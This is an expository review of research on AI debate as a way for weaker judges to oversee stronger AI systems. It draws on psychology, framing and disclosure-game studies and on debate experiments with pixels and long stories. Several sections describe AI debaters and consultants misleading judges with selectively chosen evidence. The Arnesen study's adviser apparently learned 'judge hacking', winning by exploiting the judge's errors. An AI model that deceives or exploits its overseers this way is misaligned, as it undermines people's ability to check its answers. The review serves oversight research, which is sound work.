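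Selective exposure has little room to occur in a debate with a fixed format, because the judge receives both sides' statements without asking for them. It could arise when the judge chooses which debater to question, which claim to pursue, which passages to reread, or when to stop and give a verdict. A judge who leans towards Bali might ask Bob for more about the beaches and never return to Alice's point about the passport. Such a choice could matter more in a consultancy, where there is no opponent to bring up the passport.

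The figure of 0.36 does not directly measure this risk, because Hart and colleagues left out experiments on which questions people ask. They did so because a question can produce an unwelcome answer. For example, someone who suspects a stranger is an extravert may ask whether the stranger enjoys parties, and hear that the stranger hates them. A judge's leading question is less dangerous when the debater answering it is honest or an opponent can comment on the answer.

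### Persuasive arguments theory

When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, their views often become more extreme, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) cite a well-known example from 1969, in which French students who already liked de Gaulle and disliked Americans held both attitudes more strongly after discussing them. In the 1970s, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur explained the effect with persuasive arguments theory.

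According to the theory, each person knows only some of the arguments on an issue, and discussion changes people's opinions by introducing them to arguments they did not know. The opinion that emerges depends on which arguments the members happened to bring. An argument has an effect only if it is both new to the listener and convincing. Vinokur and Burnstein (1978) examined these two properties separately in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*.

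Suppose three friends are planning a holiday, and each knows two arguments for Alaska and one for Bali. If they all know the same three arguments, they learn nothing new from discussing them. If each knows a different pair of arguments for Alaska but the same one for Bali, they leave knowing six for Alaska and one for Bali, so Alaska's lead has grown from one argument to five. They are better informed, but their information is more lopsided. If the full pool contains those six arguments for Alaska and four for Bali, a fourth friend who knows the other three for Bali would cut the lead to two, the same as in the full pool.

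The main rival to persuasive arguments theory in the 1970s was social comparison, the view that people learn during a discussion where others stand and shift so as to compare well with them. If a group contains two opposing camps, social comparison implies that the camps should move further apart, while persuasive arguments theory implies that they should move closer together, because each camp hears arguments it did not know. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in groups of this kind. The camps moved much closer together, and the groups also polarized in the usual way, but comparatively little. The camps converged less on popular topics, where people had presumably heard most of the arguments already.

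Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that both arguments and social comparison shift opinions, with arguments making it easier for people to move in the direction that social comparison already motivates. Burnstein and Vinokur replied, in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, that arguments alone were an adequate explanation. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, mostly supported the theory but found a problem with the version that treats an opinion as the weighted average of the arguments a person knows. Four equally strong arguments have the same average as two, yet the number of arguments made a difference. Brauer and his co-authors proposed another mechanism, in which people's opinions become more extreme when they repeat them, even without new arguments.

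A debate between AI systems resembles the group with two camps, since the judge hears from both sides. If persuasive arguments theory is right, the judge's opinion should depend on how many convincing arguments were new to the judge, and repeating a familiar point should have little effect. Unlike the students in these discussions, who said what they happened to know and think of, a trained debater can search a much larger pool of arguments and offer whichever are most likely to persuade. The theory explains why this selection matters, but it does not guarantee that competition between debaters will make the selection representative.

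### Competing frames, together and weeks apart

The closest research on competition between selected arguments comes from political science, in studies of frames, which emphasize one consideration in a dispute over others. For example, someone can present a rally by an extremist group as a matter of free speech or public safety. Dozens of early experiments gave people one frame or the other and found that their opinions differed depending on which they saw. Few political disputes are so one-sided, so Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when people see both frames.

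*Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) reports experiments in which adults and students gave their opinions on such a rally and on limits on urban growth. Some participants read one frame, while others read combinations of opposing frames. When participants read two strong opposing frames, the effects tended to cancel out, and opinions stayed close to those of people who had read no frame.

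In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman compared people who received opposing messages together with people who received them days or weeks apart. Messages received together again tended to offset each other. When the messages were separated, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who evaluated each message deliberately as it arrived held on to their first opinion and gave the earlier message more weight. Miller and Campbell found the same general pattern when a week separated the two sides of the vaporizer trial.

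Later work suggests that competition generally helps. In *Real, but Limited* (2022), Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, a frame had a moderate effect on people's attitudes, but the effect was much weaker when they also saw an opposing frame.

Political Science Now describes experiments that tested whether hearing the other side makes people defend their original view more strongly. An AI model tailored opposing arguments to each participant. People who read neutral or mildly opposing arguments either moderated their views or did not change them. The results for emotionally charged arguments were less reassuring, so the tone of a debate may matter as well as its content.

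Hearing both sides protects people less when one side's frame is stronger. In Chong and Druckman's 2007 experiments, opinion followed the stronger frame, and strength mattered more than how often people heard a frame. A frame counted as strong if other people had found it persuasive, whether or not it was true or important. A judge who hears both sides of a debate may still be misled if the debater with the right answer picks a weak argument when a better one was available.

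## Debates with room for only a few pieces of evidence

In the framing experiments, opinion followed whichever frame people found stronger, whether or not it was true. Economists have studied a setting more favourable to the truth, in which rival advocates know all the facts, can't fake evidence, and choose what to show as well as anyone could. If even these advocates fail to show the evidence that matters when the judge has little time, more skilful debaters won't solve the problem, and any solution has to come from the rules of the debate.

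### Advocates with unlimited room

Suppose there are ten facts about Bali, each good or bad, and a traveller rates the island by the number of good ones. Bali's advocate knows all ten, can prove any of them and wants the highest rating. An advocate with ten good facts will prove all ten, because holding any back risks a lower rating. The traveller can therefore infer that an advocate who proves fewer than ten good facts has at most nine. An advocate with nine then has a reason to prove all nine, and the same argument applies to eight, seven and so on down to zero. Economists call this unravelling, and Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, traces it to two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom.

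If the traveller is sceptical and counts every unproved fact as bad, a single advocate reveals everything and a rival would add nothing. Many people are less sceptical. Enke's participants knew that the computer was hiding numbers from them, but many still ignored the missing numbers.

Unravelling can also fail when the judge gives a verdict instead of a rating. Suppose the traveller will go to Bali if at least four of the ten facts are good, and expects about five to be good before hearing anything. The traveller will then go even if the advocate proves nothing. An advocate with ten good facts gains nothing by proving them, so the traveller can no longer infer from silence that the advocate has only two. Lipman shows that this outcome is stable, and so is one in which the advocate proves everything. An AI debate also ends in a verdict, so an adviser with no opponent could exploit a judge's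 favourable first impression by keeping quiet.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition can make up for a judge who lacks this scepticism. They found that it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Suppose an advocate for Alaska joins in, with the same access to the facts. The traveller believes the evidence so far and is about to choose the wrong destination. This mistake harms one of the two advocates, because each wants the traveller to go somewhere different. That advocate can prove the facts that would correct the mistake, and gains by doing so. The exchange stops only when neither advocate can gain by adding a fact, and by then the traveller has the right answer.

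Competition between informed parties doesn't guarantee that a judge will learn the relevant facts. Two travel agents who both sell trips to Bali, for example, would both keep quiet about the rainy season, and an unsophisticated traveller would never hear of it. AI debate avoids this problem by making one debater's win the other's loss. But for debate to bring out the relevant facts, every such fact must also be provable, the debater hurt by an omission must know which fact to prove, and there must be enough room to prove it, which a short debate doesn't provide.

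### Room for a single fact

When only a few pieces of evidence can be shown, unravelling stops even with a perfectly sceptical judge. In a model by Fishman and Hagerty that Lipman describes, a product has several features, each good or bad, and the seller can demonstrate only one. Suppose there are five features, each equally likely to be good or bad. The buyer expects 2.5 good ones before the demonstration. If the seller demonstrates a good feature picked at random, the buyer learns only that the product has at least one, and now expects about 2.6.

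The buyer learns much more if both of them treat the features as a numbered list and the seller shows the first good one. Showing feature 1 then raises the expected number of good features to 3, while showing feature 4 lowers it to 1.5, because it means the first three are bad. The seller shows one good feature in either case, but how much the buyer learns from it depends on what the buyer can infer about the others.

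Opponents can achieve still more with one piece of evidence if they speak in turn. Lipman gives an example from work with Seppi in which two lawyers argue over the size of a client's damages. The client's lawyer wants a large award and the opposing lawyer wants a small one. Only the opposing lawyer has any evidence, and it can rule out only one figure. The client's lawyer names a figure first. The judge accepts it unless the opposing lawyer rules it out, in which case the judge accepts the opposing lawyer's figure.

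Suppose the true damages are $40,000 and the client's lawyer claims $100,000. The second lawyer proves that the damages are not $100,000 and says they are zero, and the judge awards nothing. The client's lawyer does better by claiming $40,000, which no evidence can refute. The judge then gets the right figure without knowing what range was plausible or what outcome each lawyer wanted. This doesn't work if both lawyers speak at the same time, because the opposing lawyer has to know which figure to rule out.

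The threat of refutation keeps the first lawyer honest only if it is credible. If the second lawyer misses the refutation more than 40% of the time, the first lawyer does better on average by claiming $100,000 than by telling the truth.

### Five facts, of which the judge hears two

In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein asked which rules of debate lead to the fewest wrong verdicts when there is room for only two facts. In their model, each of five independent facts favours one side or the other, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The facts count equally, so the right verdict goes to the side with at least three. The debaters know all five facts and the judge knows none. A debater can only raise facts that favour their own side, and can't lie about them.

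Glazer and Rubinstein counted the combinations in which a set of rules leads to the wrong verdict. A judge who always picks the same side without listening is wrong in 16 of the 32 combinations.

With a single speaker, the obvious rule is that the speaker wins by raising any two favourable facts. This gives the wrong result in all ten cases where exactly two facts favour the speaker. A better rule divides the five facts into two groups, 1–2–3 and 4–5, and requires both facts raised to come from the same group. A speaker with three or more favourable facts always has two in one group, so a speaker who deserves to win never loses. A speaker with only two favourable facts wins wrongly if they are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. No rule for a single speaker makes fewer than four mistakes.

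Two speakers who each raise one fact at the same time do slightly worse, with a minimum of five mistakes if a fifty-fifty chance of a wrong verdict counts as half a mistake. Neither can respond to the other, so under the best rule that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, the verdict in ten of the combinations depends on guessing what the opponent will raise.

When the speakers take turns, the minimum is three mistakes, but only if the judge is particular about replies. One of the best rules is:

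| Fact the first speaker raises | Facts with which the second speaker can win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If facts 2, 3 and 5 favour the first speaker, that speaker raises fact 2 and wins, because the second speaker has neither of the facts that would answer it. If only facts 1 and 4 favour the first speaker, the second speaker can answer either one with fact 2. The rule gives the wrong result when the first speaker has only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4, but wins, and when the first speaker has facts 1, 3 and 5 but loses.

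Under the restricted rule, fact 4 answers fact 3 but fact 5 does not, even though facts 4 and 5 matter equally. Treating all replies alike would be barely better than not listening. If every reply counted, the second speaker would win with a single favourable fact, and the verdict would be wrong in 15 combinations. If no reply counted, the first speaker would win with a single favourable fact, and the verdict would be wrong in 15 others. Under the restricted rule, a second speaker who answers fact 3 with anything but fact 4 in effect admits that fact 4 favours the other side, so the judge learns about a third fact after hearing only two.

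Glazer and Rubinstein prove that under every optimal rule, there are two facts such that neither is a good answer to the other. In the table above, facts 1 and 3 are such a pair.

People seem to have some feeling for rules of this kind. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it was getting worse in Bangkok, and the students could answer with good news from one of four cities. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. In a similar question about television programmes, 69% of 58 students preferred to answer a report about Tuesday with one about Wednesday rather than Thursday. The samples are small, and the students said what they would argue, not what would have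 convinced them. But if judges also expect an answer to be close to the point it addresses, a debater who uses evidence from a less similar case may be less persuasive, even if that evidence is just as strong.

Rules that are easy to describe do worse than the optimal rule. In the example of the capitals, suppose a reply to a Far Eastern city must concern the other Far Eastern city, and a reply to one of the remaining three cities must concern another of those three. This rule leads to seven mistakes, the fewest for any rule that refers only to those two regions. Requiring a single speaker to present two cities from the same region leads to only four.

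| Format | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One speaker, any two facts | 10 |
| One speaker, two facts from the same group | 4 |
| Two speakers at once, best rule | 5 |
| Two speakers in turn, any reply counts | 15 |
| Two speakers in turn, reply from the same region | 7 |
| Two speakers in turn, best rule | 3 |
| One speaker lists three facts, the other refutes one | 0 |

In this model, adding an opponent helps little. Improving the rule for a single speaker removes six mistakes, and adding an opponent with the best possible rule removes one more. The judge and the debaters also have to agree on what a reply implies. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a more natural understanding for speakers who take turns, in which each raises the first favourable fact on the list, starting after the opponent's fact if possible, but it leads to seven mistakes.

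The debate in the last row of the table has a different rule about what the debaters may say. The first speaker names three facts as favourable without proving any of them, and the second wins only by proving that one of them isn't. The first speaker can't lose if three facts are favourable, but must include a false claim if only two are. The judge needs to check only one fact and is never wrong. The same rule would break the tie in the earlier pool of six arguments against four. If each advocate had to name six sound arguments, the one defending the right answer could do it, but the one defending the wrong answer would have to invent at least two. As with the lawyers, this works only if the opponent finds the false item.

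### Handwritten digits and a handful of pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate with limited evidence in their 2018 paper. Language models of the time were too weak to debate, so the debaters were search programs, their arguments were single pixels, and the judge was a small image classifier. The experiment is still useful here because every debate drew on a known pool of evidence, which the experimenters could also sample at random.

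The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers first trained the judge to recognize digits from six randomly chosen lit pixels, or four in a second version. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing one lit pixel at a time. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them. The judge decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

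In one example from Irving and colleagues, the digit is a 5 and the liar says it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which a 6 would also have. The honest debater reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

The researchers also tried a harder version in which the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy, 6 pixels | Accuracy, 4 pixels |
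|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Debate with a named lie, honest debater first | 87.4% | 83.8% |
| Debate with a named lie, liar first | 90.4% | 86.7% |
| Debate without a named lie, honest debater first | 67.4% | 51.0% |
| Debate without a named lie, liar first | 81.5% | 68.4% |

Averaged over who went first, debate with a named lie was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. These figures somewhat overstate debate's advantage over random pixels, because the judge in the debate chose between two digits, an easier task than choosing among all ten. Without a named lie, the debate judge also chose among ten, and the averages were 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Those are 15 and 11.5 points higher than with random pixels, a gain that came from better selection alone.

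Going second was an advantage because the second debater could respond to the first. It gave the honest debater about 3 points when the liar had named a digit, and 14 to 17 points when the liar hadn't. A liar who could also change the lie in response to the honest debater's pixels gained the most. The advantage can't be an order effect like those psychologists find in jurors, because the judge saw all the pixels together, with no record of which came first.

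Most of the lies that worked were about two digits. The judge was easily convinced that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest this happened because the debaters could reveal only lit pixels. The best evidence that a digit isn't an 8 is a dark spot where an 8 would have a line, and the honest debater wasn't allowed to show one. Lipman describes the same difficulty with money: someone can prove they have at least $10 by showing it, but can't prove that they have no more hidden. If the rules exclude a kind of evidence, debaters can't expose the lies that only this evidence would disprove.

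Irving and colleagues also played a version among people, in which two debaters described a photograph of a cat or a dog to a judge who couldn't see it. They could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel, which was always genuine. The pixel was more useful as a threat than as evidence, because if one debater lied about the colour of a spot, the other could reveal that spot and win. A debater who didn't reveal the spot conceded the claim. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they didn't run a formal experiment.

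### Consultancy and weaker debaters

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it couldn't show whether a single adviser would have chosen pixels just as well. A 2026 follow-up added a single adviser, a setup called consultancy. The judge saw four of the 36 squares in each image. In consultancy, one agent named what the image showed and picked all four squares. In debate, a second agent picked two of the four to make the judge doubt the first agent's answer. The follow-up used digits, pictures of clothing and photographs of objects, both in their original form and altered to remove simple statistical differences between the classes.

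The researchers also varied how hard the agents tried to win. An agent at full strength chose the best option available. Weaker agents chose at random from their best few options, and the weakest chose at random from all of them. With random squares, the first agent could only name the class that the judge would favour on average over every possible selection. The table gives the share of images that the first agent named correctly, for a judge trained on random squares:

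| Images | Random squares | Consultancy, full strength | Debate, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The harder the consultant tried, the less often its answer was right, because it found unusual sets of squares that misled the judge. Debate prevented most of this damage, and at full strength it beat consultancy by 5 to 23 points. But it was hardly better than random squares, and sometimes worse. Even at the strength that suited debate best, it never beat random squares by more than 2.9 points. The judge would have been right on 97% of the altered clothing pictures if shown the most helpful squares, so there was plenty of room for improvement.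 The opponent mainly stopped the first agent from exploiting the judge and did little to bring out better evidence.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the researchers trained the judge on the selections that the agents actually made. On the original digits, with a judge that could also see the first agent's answer, consultancy was right 94.4% of the time, and the different versions of debate were right about 88% to 94% of the time. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's analysis, in which a sophisticated judge may not need competition, because the trained judges had learned how to interpret evidence chosen by an interested party.

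The comparison with random evidence probably won't carry over to most debates. Four random squares are often enough to identify a digit, but four random lines from a novel will rarely answer a question about its plot. Training the judge also required the correct labels, which nobody has for the questions that debate is meant to settle. A human judge without that training is more like the judge in the table, for whom an opposing debater was valuable protection.

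### One path through a tree of arguments

Theory gives more reason for optimism about debate than these results do. Irving and colleagues claim that two debaters who play as well as possible can settle a question by showing the judge a single line of argument, even if the full tree of arguments and replies is too large for anyone to read.

The simplest case is a debate of two statements. Alice answers a question *q* and makes a statement *x* in support, Bob replies with *y*, and the judge applies some quick test *H* to decide whether Alice's answer stands. Alice can win against any opponent if:

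there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes

The judge sees only one statement from Alice and one reply from Bob. Bob wants to win, so he would have used any reply that could defeat Alice's statement. If his best reply fails, his other replies would have failed too. Likewise, if Bob defeats Alice's best statement, her other statements would also have lost. These two statements are therefore enough to decide the matter, although they are far from a representative sample of what each could have said.

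Each additional alternating turn in a debate extends the range of questions that the same judge can decide. Irving and colleagues show that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge performs only quick calculations, and the number of statements stays manageable as the question grows.

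Their example of counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers and how many are in each half of that range. The judge checks that the two halves add up to her total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in two, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Alice can defend a true count wherever Bob takes the argument, but if she lied, at least one path exposes her, and Bob can choose it. If both play perfectly, seeing only 20 of the more than a million possible disputes doesn't change the judge's verdict.

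The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation and that the judge is always right about the last step. The digit classifier wasn't always right. When it saw six pixels and the liar had to name a false digit, the liar still won 11% of the time, even though both debaters could search many possible sequences of pixels and test them on the judge beforehand.

The judge also has to accept that one flawed step is enough to defeat the whole argument. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people may find this unintuitive, in which case judges would need explicit instructions. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still side with Bob because of the moving one. Competitive debating encourages the opposite habit by penalizing speakers who leave any of their opponent's points unanswered.

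Many questions depend on the combined weight of several pieces of evidence, none of them decisive alone. Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarize the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the pieces combine in a way as simple as addition, as they do in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, but they aren't sure it works in general. A judge who doesn't understand how to combine probabilities may be unable to tell a fair summary from a distorted one.

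Finally, the judge must be willing to follow the argument to its end, even when it relies on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest checking this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion still switches sides during the last few statements, the debate has stopped too early and the verdict depends on who spoke last.

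## Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Many debate experiments from 2022 to 2024 used questions about a long story instead of images. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge depended on the passages they chose to quote, so the effect of their choices is easier to see here than in most debates. The AI debaters were models from 2023 and 2024, so we can learn little from these experiments about how well current systems argue.

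The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most of the debates used science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters, which few judges would have read. Researchers picked questions that people answered correctly with unlimited time but mostly got wrong after 45 seconds with the text. They kept two of the four answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

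*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives an example of a debate about a family travelling through space. The judge must decide whether they are missionaries who want to colonize planets or are hoping to make money. One debater quotes a woman who plans to have many children so that a community can grow. The other quotes the grandfather boasting that he made a hundred million dollars. A judge who saw only one of these quotations could easily accept the answer it supports.

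### Two failures in 2022

In the first attempts, reading arguments did not make judges more accurate. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a text to write a convincing argument for each answer, and judges read both arguments before choosing. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by most of the same researchers, added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

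These judges could also skim the text for 90 seconds. Michael and colleagues suspect that skimming was more informative than the debaters' arguments and snippets, so judges may have paid little attention to the debate. Skimming also gave them a sample of the evidence that neither debater had chosen.

Michael and colleagues mention two other possible reasons for the failure. The debaters never had to defend their arguments against more than one reply, and the judges couldn't ask questions. Their 2023 experiment removed all three obstacles at once, so we can't tell from its better result which of them had mattered.

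### Human debaters and hidden evidence

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 members of New York University's debating team. Judges never saw the story itself. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations that the software certified as genuine. Together, the two debaters could therefore reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate, with a small score penalty for each extra round.

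The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Yet they saw less of the story in debates. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story, compared with 4.0 rounds and 5.8% for the average consultancy. Advisers arguing for the wrong answer still deceived the judge 40% of the time, so seeing more evidence evidently doesn't protect a judge when the person choosing it wants to mislead.

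The researchers then read the transcripts behind the wrong verdicts, about 25 in each format, and often found more than one cause for an error. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate the opponent could supply that evidence, but in 46% of the failed debates the debater with the right answer left out something important. Hidden or unused evidence therefore played a part in about half the errors in each format. The researchers made these judgments in hindsight, and nobody tested them by adding the missing passage to a debate and showing it to a new judge.

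Another third of the failed debates ended too soon. The judge stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could answer the decisive argument. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations.

The participants also discussed tactics between sessions. One piece of advice for consultancy judges was to ask for quotations from parts of the story that the adviser had not covered, even parts picked at random, so that they would see some evidence the adviser had not chosen. When a judge asked for evidence for the other answer, however, the adviser could simply reply that the story contained none.

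When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared. Human judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. The two AI debaters together quoted 127 new characters per round, compared with 362 for human debaters, and about a third of the text they quoted was repeated. GPT-4 was also bad at misleading judges. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the correct one, so there was little deception for debate to prevent.

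### Choosing the best of sixteen arguments

Akbir Khan and colleagues made AI debaters more persuasive by changing how they selected their arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), they used a method called best-of-*N* sampling:

1. The debater writes *N* versions of its next argument, for example 16.
2. The software places each version in the transcript beside a dummy reply, in which the opponent merely insists on being right.
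3. A second AI model, which has not read the story, estimates how likely it would be to side with the debater after reading each version.
4. The version with the highest estimate goes into the debate, and the judge never sees the others.

In one example, the question is whether a narrator regards a suspected con man as a hero. Two arguments for "no" relied on different quotations and received estimates of 99.98% and 95%, so the debater used the one with the higher estimate.

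Khan and colleagues tested the effect of selection directly by having two GPT-3.5 debaters argue about the same stories. One used the best of 16 arguments, as ranked by GPT-4-Turbo, and the other used a single attempt. Each argued both sides of every question, so a 50% win rate would mean that selection had no effect. The debater with 16 attempts won 77% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge. It still won 73% of the time with Claude 2.1 as the judge and 64% with GPT-3.5. Some of the gap may come from the sampling settings, which produced more varied text when there were 16 attempts. The benefit levelled off, and a GPT-4-Turbo debater gained nothing from choosing among 32 arguments instead of 16.

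A debater that selects its arguments better therefore often beats an equally capable opponent. But when both debaters used this method, a GPT-4-Turbo judge became more accurate as *N* increased. In consultancy, the same judge became less accurate as the adviser chose from more arguments.

Part of the fall in consultancy is arithmetic. Let *r* be the share of right answers that the adviser persuades the judge to accept, and *w* the share of wrong ones. Since the adviser argues for each equally often:

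accuracy = (*r* + 1 − *w*) / 2

An adviser who always persuades the judge leaves the judge's accuracy at 50%. If the judge already accepts most right answers, a more persuasive adviser can raise *w* much more than *r*, and accuracy falls. Khan and colleagues suggest this happened because earlier training had made their models good at defending right answers, so searching for better arguments helped them more when they defended wrong ones. The candidate arguments for wrong answers also varied more in persuasiveness, so there were more weak ones to discard during selection.

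In a debate, the judge's accuracy is how often the debater with the right answer wins. Better selection of arguments helped that debater more than it helped the opponent. Telling the truth was an advantage, and a greater one for more persuasive debaters.

Khan and colleagues also tested human judges. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments, with 16 attempts at each, and the total number of words was the same in both formats. Human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw no arguments. GPT-4-Turbo, judging the same questions, was right 76% of the time in debate, 54% in consultancy and 48% without arguments. Hearing from an adviser who might be lying therefore improved the model's accuracy by only six percentage points. Letting people question the debaters between rounds made no difference to how often they judged correctly.

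### Verified quotations

A judge who can't read the story needs protection against invented evidence. In these debates, a program compared each quotation with the story, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and marked it as verified if the words matched exactly. AI judges benefited from the marks only when their instructions emphasized the marks. With the first set of instructions, they believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones.

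Khan and colleagues also tried debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy. The arguments tended to help the side with the wrong answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, conclude that verification contributed more to the judge's accuracy than argument did. They doubt that people supervising much more capable AI systems will have such a convenient verification tool.

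A genuine quotation can still mislead if the next sentence contradicts it. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the whole story, compared with 75.6% when it judged debates. The 17-point gap is one estimate of how much judges lose by depending on the debaters. Not all of it comes from missing passages, because the judge in the debate also had to resist misleading arguments.

The human judges made 161 mistakes in 953 verdicts, and Khan and colleagues classified their causes in much the same way as Michael and colleagues had. A verdict can have several causes, so the percentages overlap:

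| Cause of the wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues: debate | Michael and colleagues: consultancy | Khan and colleagues: debate | Khan and colleagues: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from an adviser with the wrong answer | – | 52% | – | 74% |
| Debater or adviser with the right answer used evidence poorly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Judge was inattentive | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |

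In two thirds of the failed AI debates, the debater defending the correct answer chose its quotations badly. Often the story contained a passage that clearly proved the answer or refuted the opponent, but the debater quoted a different passage or repeated an earlier quotation. Better debaters could avoid many of these errors, but some failures would remain, because in 26% of the failed debates the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all. For instance, a story may show that a character is lonely without containing any sentence that proves it.

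### Debaters trained to win

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to argue better, whereas best-of-*N* sampling leaves the debater unchanged. On its turn, the model wrote two speeches, and the software played out the rest of the debate after each one. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the speech that had left the judge more confident in the model's side. They trained an adviser for consultancy in a similar way. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts, partly so that it wouldn't agree with an adviser too readily.

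Training raised the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the researchers never told the debater which answers were correct. Training also made the adviser in consultancy more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy there stayed flat. Khan and colleagues had seen accuracy fall in consultancy, and the results perhaps differ because this judge was less susceptible to flattery.

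The debater and the adviser learned to select evidence in different ways. After training, the debater's speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words as before. The adviser's contained 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. The debater's methods also worked on another judge. Across stages of training, its win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for the adviser. The adviser seems to have learned some judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting an error the judge regularly makes instead of by being right.

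Arnesen and colleagues also separated two benefits of having an opponent: the judge sees evidence for the other answer, and someone rebuts misleading claims. They compared debate with three forms of consultancy, averaging over the stages of training:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, who is wrong half the time | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
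| An adviser for each answer in a single transcript, neither of whom can reply to the other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Of the 9-point gap in accuracy between ordinary consultancy and debate, 7 points appear before either side can reply to the other. Debates with one round, which have no rebuttals, were also about as accurate as debates with two. The judge in these debates mainly needed someone to select evidence for each side, as did the readers in the school merger experiment.

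This doesn't settle how useful rebuttal could be. A small 2024 model may have been bad at it, or the judge may have ignored good rebuttals. The threat of rebuttal is also supposed to deter false claims, and advisers who never face an opponent aren't under that threat. This may partly explain the last 2 points, because the debaters had trained against opponents and the advisers had not.

### When the judge has the same information

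In the experiments described so far, the debaters had an advantage that the judge could have removed by reading the story. An AI system more capable than its supervisor might instead know more or reason better about material that both can see. Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations on nine sets of questions. Three sets came with a text that only the debaters could read. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as the debaters and advisers, and four AI models of different strengths served as judges.

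Debate beat consultancy in both situations, but that is a low bar when the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. The harder test is whether debate beats a judge who simply answers the question alone. With a hidden text, debate usually did, though judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. Without a hidden text, the results on the written questions depended on the judge:

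| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, no hidden text |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

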